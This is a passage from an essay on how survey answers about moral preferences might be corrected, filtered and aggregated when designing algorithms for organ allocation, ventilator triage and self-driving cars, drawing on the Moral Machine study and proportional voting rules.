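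An alternative to using survey answers is to rely on ethical theory. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, quote the philosopher John Harris, who calls the Moral Machine study "useless". They reply that the main theories disagree about many of these dilemmas and rest partly on philosophers' intuitions about cases. Those intuitions also shift with how a case is framed. They warn that ignoring the public would risk "the tyranny of the unusual few".

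Surveys can also help to make a rule legitimate. Savulescu and colleagues hold that in a democracy, a policy's match with public preferences counts in its favor, though other reasons can outweigh it. Persad adds that if a rule excludes patients with a poor outlook and their families revolt, the whole policy may work less well, and a second-best rule may be the only workable one.

Survey answers can therefore still serve as evidence or as a source of legitimacy, even though the objection rules out treating them as correct by definition. These uses call for different surveys. A survey used as evidence needs informed respondents who think independently, while one used for legitimacy must give a say to the people who will live under the rule, even if they know less. The 26 mostly academic respondents in the heart transplant study might have supplied good evidence, but they could not give a national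 policy much legitimacy.

### Excluding attributes or correcting answers

Respondents sometimes use facts about patients that many ethicists would rule out. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, asked 505 people in the United Kingdom to rate 30 features of COVID-19 patients. The scale ran from −3, for a feature that should count strongly against getting a ventilator, to +3. These were some of the averages:

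| The patient | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Will die very soon without a ventilator | +2.02 |
| Has several dependents | +1.06 |
| Has a lower chance of surviving even with a ventilator | −0.21 |
| Caught the virus through needless risks | −0.41 |
| Committed a violent crime in the past | −0.65 |

A designer who used these averages as weights would penalize a past violent crime three times as heavily as a poor chance of survival. The British Medical Association's guidance, which Chan and colleagues used for comparison, includes survival but not crime among the relevant factors. The survival penalty is smaller partly because respondents disagreed about it, with 51% counting a low chance of survival against the patient and 28% in the patient's favor. More than three quarters said that being female or belonging to a minority race should not count either way.

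One remedy is to leave objectionable attributes out of the formula. A German government commission on self-driving cars did this when it prohibited distinguishing between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. This prohibition rules out the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the Moral Machine data.

Kim and colleagues observe that leaving out an attribute is an ethical choice. The Moral Machine did not include race, so its results only partly reflect what people prefer, and nobody has justified the preferences that remain. This criticism is fair when designers present the results as simply the public's view, but less so when they say what they excluded and why.

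Excluding traits such as race and wealth can also fail in practice, because a patient's postal code may reveal them. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) therefore suggests comparing how often otherwise similar Black and white patients would get a kidney, then correcting the program for any gap. This check requires keeping data on patients' race, even though the program must not use race to choose between them.

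They also propose correcting people's answers for ignorance and confusion. They model this on a 1976 opinion by US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can test such a claim by giving people different amounts of information and measuring how their answers change.

Suppose 70% of respondents would give a kidney to a light drinker over an otherwise similar heavy drinker, and 30% would flip a coin. Another group is told that the kidney would last equally long in either patient, and now 40% choose the light drinker and 60% flip a coin. The difference of 30 percentage points came from a guess about how long the kidney would last, and once that guess is corrected, the majority prefers a coin flip. A designer who simply excluded drinking as a factor would never learn that some people had used it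 to predict the outcome.

Correcting for confusion is more difficult. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose showing people patients described by three, six or nine features. If someone gives dependents a lot of weight only when shown nine features, the extra detail may have confused them. But the researchers concede that confusion could be hard to distinguish from a preference that depends on context. The person may care about dependents only in combination with another fact, such as whether anyone else could look after the children, and correcting their answer would then erase a real preference.

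### Who decides what counts as bias

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want to correct survey answers that violate the respondents' own standards. They ask respondents which features should not affect who gets a kidney, and the vast majority name race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. A respondent who then favors the richer patient has broken a rule they accept, so correcting that answer imposes no outside standard on them.

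This method works less well for the most disputed attributes. In the same preliminary surveys, most people said drinking and smoking should count, but they were divided about criminal records and dependents. Someone who still thinks a violent criminal should wait longer after learning all the facts hasn't violated their own standards. An ethicist may call this prejudice, but would need an argument that doesn't depend on the survey. Under this method, racial preferences would also have been acceptable in a society where most people openly endorsed them.

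Savulescu and colleagues add such an outside test. In their procedure, collective reflective equilibrium, researchers first remove answers that depend on wording, mood or haste. Policymakers, ethicists and members of the public then compare what is left with the leading ethical theories. A preference that most reasonable theories reject is dropped, however popular it is. Applied to self-driving cars, this drops the preference for saving women over men and keeps the preference for saving more lives, which both utilitarians and contractualists support. (Contractualists ask what people would agree to if they didn't know whose place they would be in.)

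Cases are hard when the theories disagree. Utilitarians would hold drinking against a patient only if doing so had good consequences, while a contractualist can appeal directly to what people deserve. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no ready method for handling a popular preference that some theories support and others reject. They prefer to test survey answers against theories that moral philosophers take seriously, rather than against principles the public already shares. This protects minorities from popular prejudice, but it gives philosophers a lot of influence over which public views are accepted.

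The first stage also involves a judgment. Savulescu and colleagues suggest adjusting people's stated preferences to match their behavior. Yet they also cite research in which 76% of participants wanted self-driving cars to save the most lives, while participants preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. In this case, they want laws to uphold the first preference. That seems right, because the purchase reflects self-interest more than a view about fairness, but it means behavior isn't always the better guide.

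A designer can't avoid these judgments, but can make them visible by publishing the weights before and after each correction. Critics could then see whether the result changed when the designer corrected for hasty answers, or only when the designer treated blaming people for drinking as a prejudice.

### Majorities and minorities

Even answers free of prejudice have to be combined, and the usual methods favor the majority. In the extreme case, if 51% of voters always agree with one another and the option with the most votes wins each time, that 51% decides every case (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*).

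Averaging people's weights also gives the minority less than its proportional share of decisions. Suppose 70 people care only about years of life gained and 30 care only about waiting time, with both on comparable scales. The average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. When the two groups disagree, the patient the minority favors wins only if that patient's lead in waiting time is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times the other's lead in life gained. If the differences between patients, plotted on these two scales, are spread evenly in all directions, this happens in about 26% of disputes, less than the minority's 30% share of the population.

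*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* shows that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. The groups in the example disagree about half of all pairs. If they disagreed about five pairs in six, the same 30% minority would win only about 13% of disputes, by the paper's formula. These results assume that everyone answers honestly, and strategic answers can leave the minority with nothing.

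Taking the median of each weight is harder to manipulate, but in this two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Letting one randomly chosen person decide would give the minority its 30% on average. But it would ignore everyone else's views, which is hard to accept when the decision sets policy for a whole country.

Chandak, Goel and Peters recommend voting rules that share out decisions over time. One of them, Proportional Approval Voting, gives each person 1 point for the first decision they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picks the set of decisions with the most points. If a group of seven people and a group of three disagree on ten decisions, the larger group's first win adds 7 points, but its eighth would add only about 0.9, less than the 1 point added by the smaller group's third. The highest total therefore gives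 seven decisions to the larger group and three to the smaller.

This rule works only when all the cases are known in advance, which they never are in a hospital. Another of their rules, Sequential Phragmén, can be applied to cases as they arrive but offers a weaker guarantee. It ensures only that enough decisions will each be approved by at least one member of a group, who may be a different person each time.

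One study tested voting rules, including proportional ones, on the Moral Machine data by fitting a model to each of 197 countries and letting the models vote on 100 dilemmas. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country made the same choice as a plain vote in 84% of dilemmas, so equal representation in the data didn't produce a proportional compromise. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly among countries. The study deliberately used options that countries disagreed about, because their votes on random options were very similar. The choice of rule would therefore matter less in ordinary cases.

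Proportional rules have a more serious problem in medicine, because they are fair to voters rather than patients. Two patients exactly like Ada and Ben could get opposite results in March and April because it was the minority's turn to decide. Ben might accept losing a lottery, but it is harder to tell him that he lost because people who share his priorities won last month. In the two-group example, a designer could avoid this by keeping a fixed formula and raising the weight of waiting from 0.30 to about 0.34, so that the minority would win 30% of disputes. With many groups and attributes, there may be no such simple adjustment.

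Proportionality also can't replace the judgments about bias. If 30% of respondents wanted to put immigrants last, a proportional rule would follow that preference in up to 30% of cases.

### Whose answers count

All of these methods assume that somebody has already chosen the respondents. Baum (2020) argues that society has no single ethical view for a machine to follow. Designers have to decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them, and each decision can change the result.

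Clinicians are an obvious group to consult because they understand the treatments, but Persad doubts that this makes them experts on values. Doctors learn to put their own patients first, which prepares them poorly for dividing organs among all patients. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that expert committees often have different values from the local community, which pays for public hospitals.

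Patients know what it is like to wait, but each also benefits if certain factors are given more weight. Researchers can ask them to choose as if they didn't know which patient they would be. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which this instruction made no difference in two test scenarios, though it should matter most to people on a waiting list. The general public has less at stake, but also less knowledge and less reason to think carefully.

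Another option is to let the interested parties negotiate. The US Congress left the rules for allocating organs to a network made up of transplant centers, organizations that recover organs, and laboratories. The political scientist David Weimer observed more than 100 of its committee meetings from 2021 to 2023. In *Negotiating Values* (2025), he reports that members discussed values openly but couldn't separate them from predictions about what each set of weights would do. The public weighting exercises influenced the lung score. For the other organs, they became more useful for drawing comments from a wider public.

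Unlike survey participants, committee members can change their minds about a weight after seeing a simulation. Weimer is impressed overall, but warns that the arrangement gives a lot of influence to organizations that helped cause another problem, which is that hospitals reject many organ offers. The observations also end before the dispute over the emergency change to the lung score.

A referendum would give every voter equal standing, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu object in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that it often produces a coarse result that leaves out people's reasons. Savulescu helped develop the alternative they compare with referendums, but the objection is sound. A vote to give heavy drinkers lower priority would not reveal why people wanted it, and a choice between two patients has the same limitation.

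### Four ways to use the same answers

The example of the two drinkers shows why these arguments matter. At first, 70% of respondents gave the kidney to the light drinker, but once they knew that it would last equally long in either patient, 60% wanted a coin flip.

A designer who follows the majority's original answers will always put the light drinker first, while one who follows the corrected answers will flip a coin. Under a proportional rule, the light drinker would get the kidney outright in four of every ten such cases, and the other six would be decided by a coin flip.

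Using survey answers only to break ties, as in the kidney exchange study, limits how many people the public's preferences can harm. The program would never give up a transplant to favor a light drinker. But when a light drinker and a heavy drinker are otherwise equal, the heavy drinker would lose every time under the original answers.

If the answers are one input to deliberation, a committee would see both sets of answers and ask the remaining 40% why they still favor the light drinker. Some might say that people should bear the consequences of their choices. The committee would then have to decide whether that is a good reason, knowing that the main ethical theories disagree. It might choose the coin flip anyway because most informed respondents can accept it. The Moral Machine's creators want their data to have a similar role. *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*,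 their article in Behavioral Scientist, says that crowdsourcing should inform policymakers and that popular views aren't always right.

Someone who agrees with Harris would set survey answers aside and start from moral theory. Kim and colleagues would also start from principles, such as respect for autonomy, but would use observation to check whether an action meets the conditions those principles set. A survey might show whether patients had agreed to a rule, but not whether the rule was fair. Because the principles set necessary conditions, they can rule out a bad policy but may leave several acceptable ones. A designer who had excluded drinking as a criterion on principle would still need to know how many years of life should count as much as one year of waiting.
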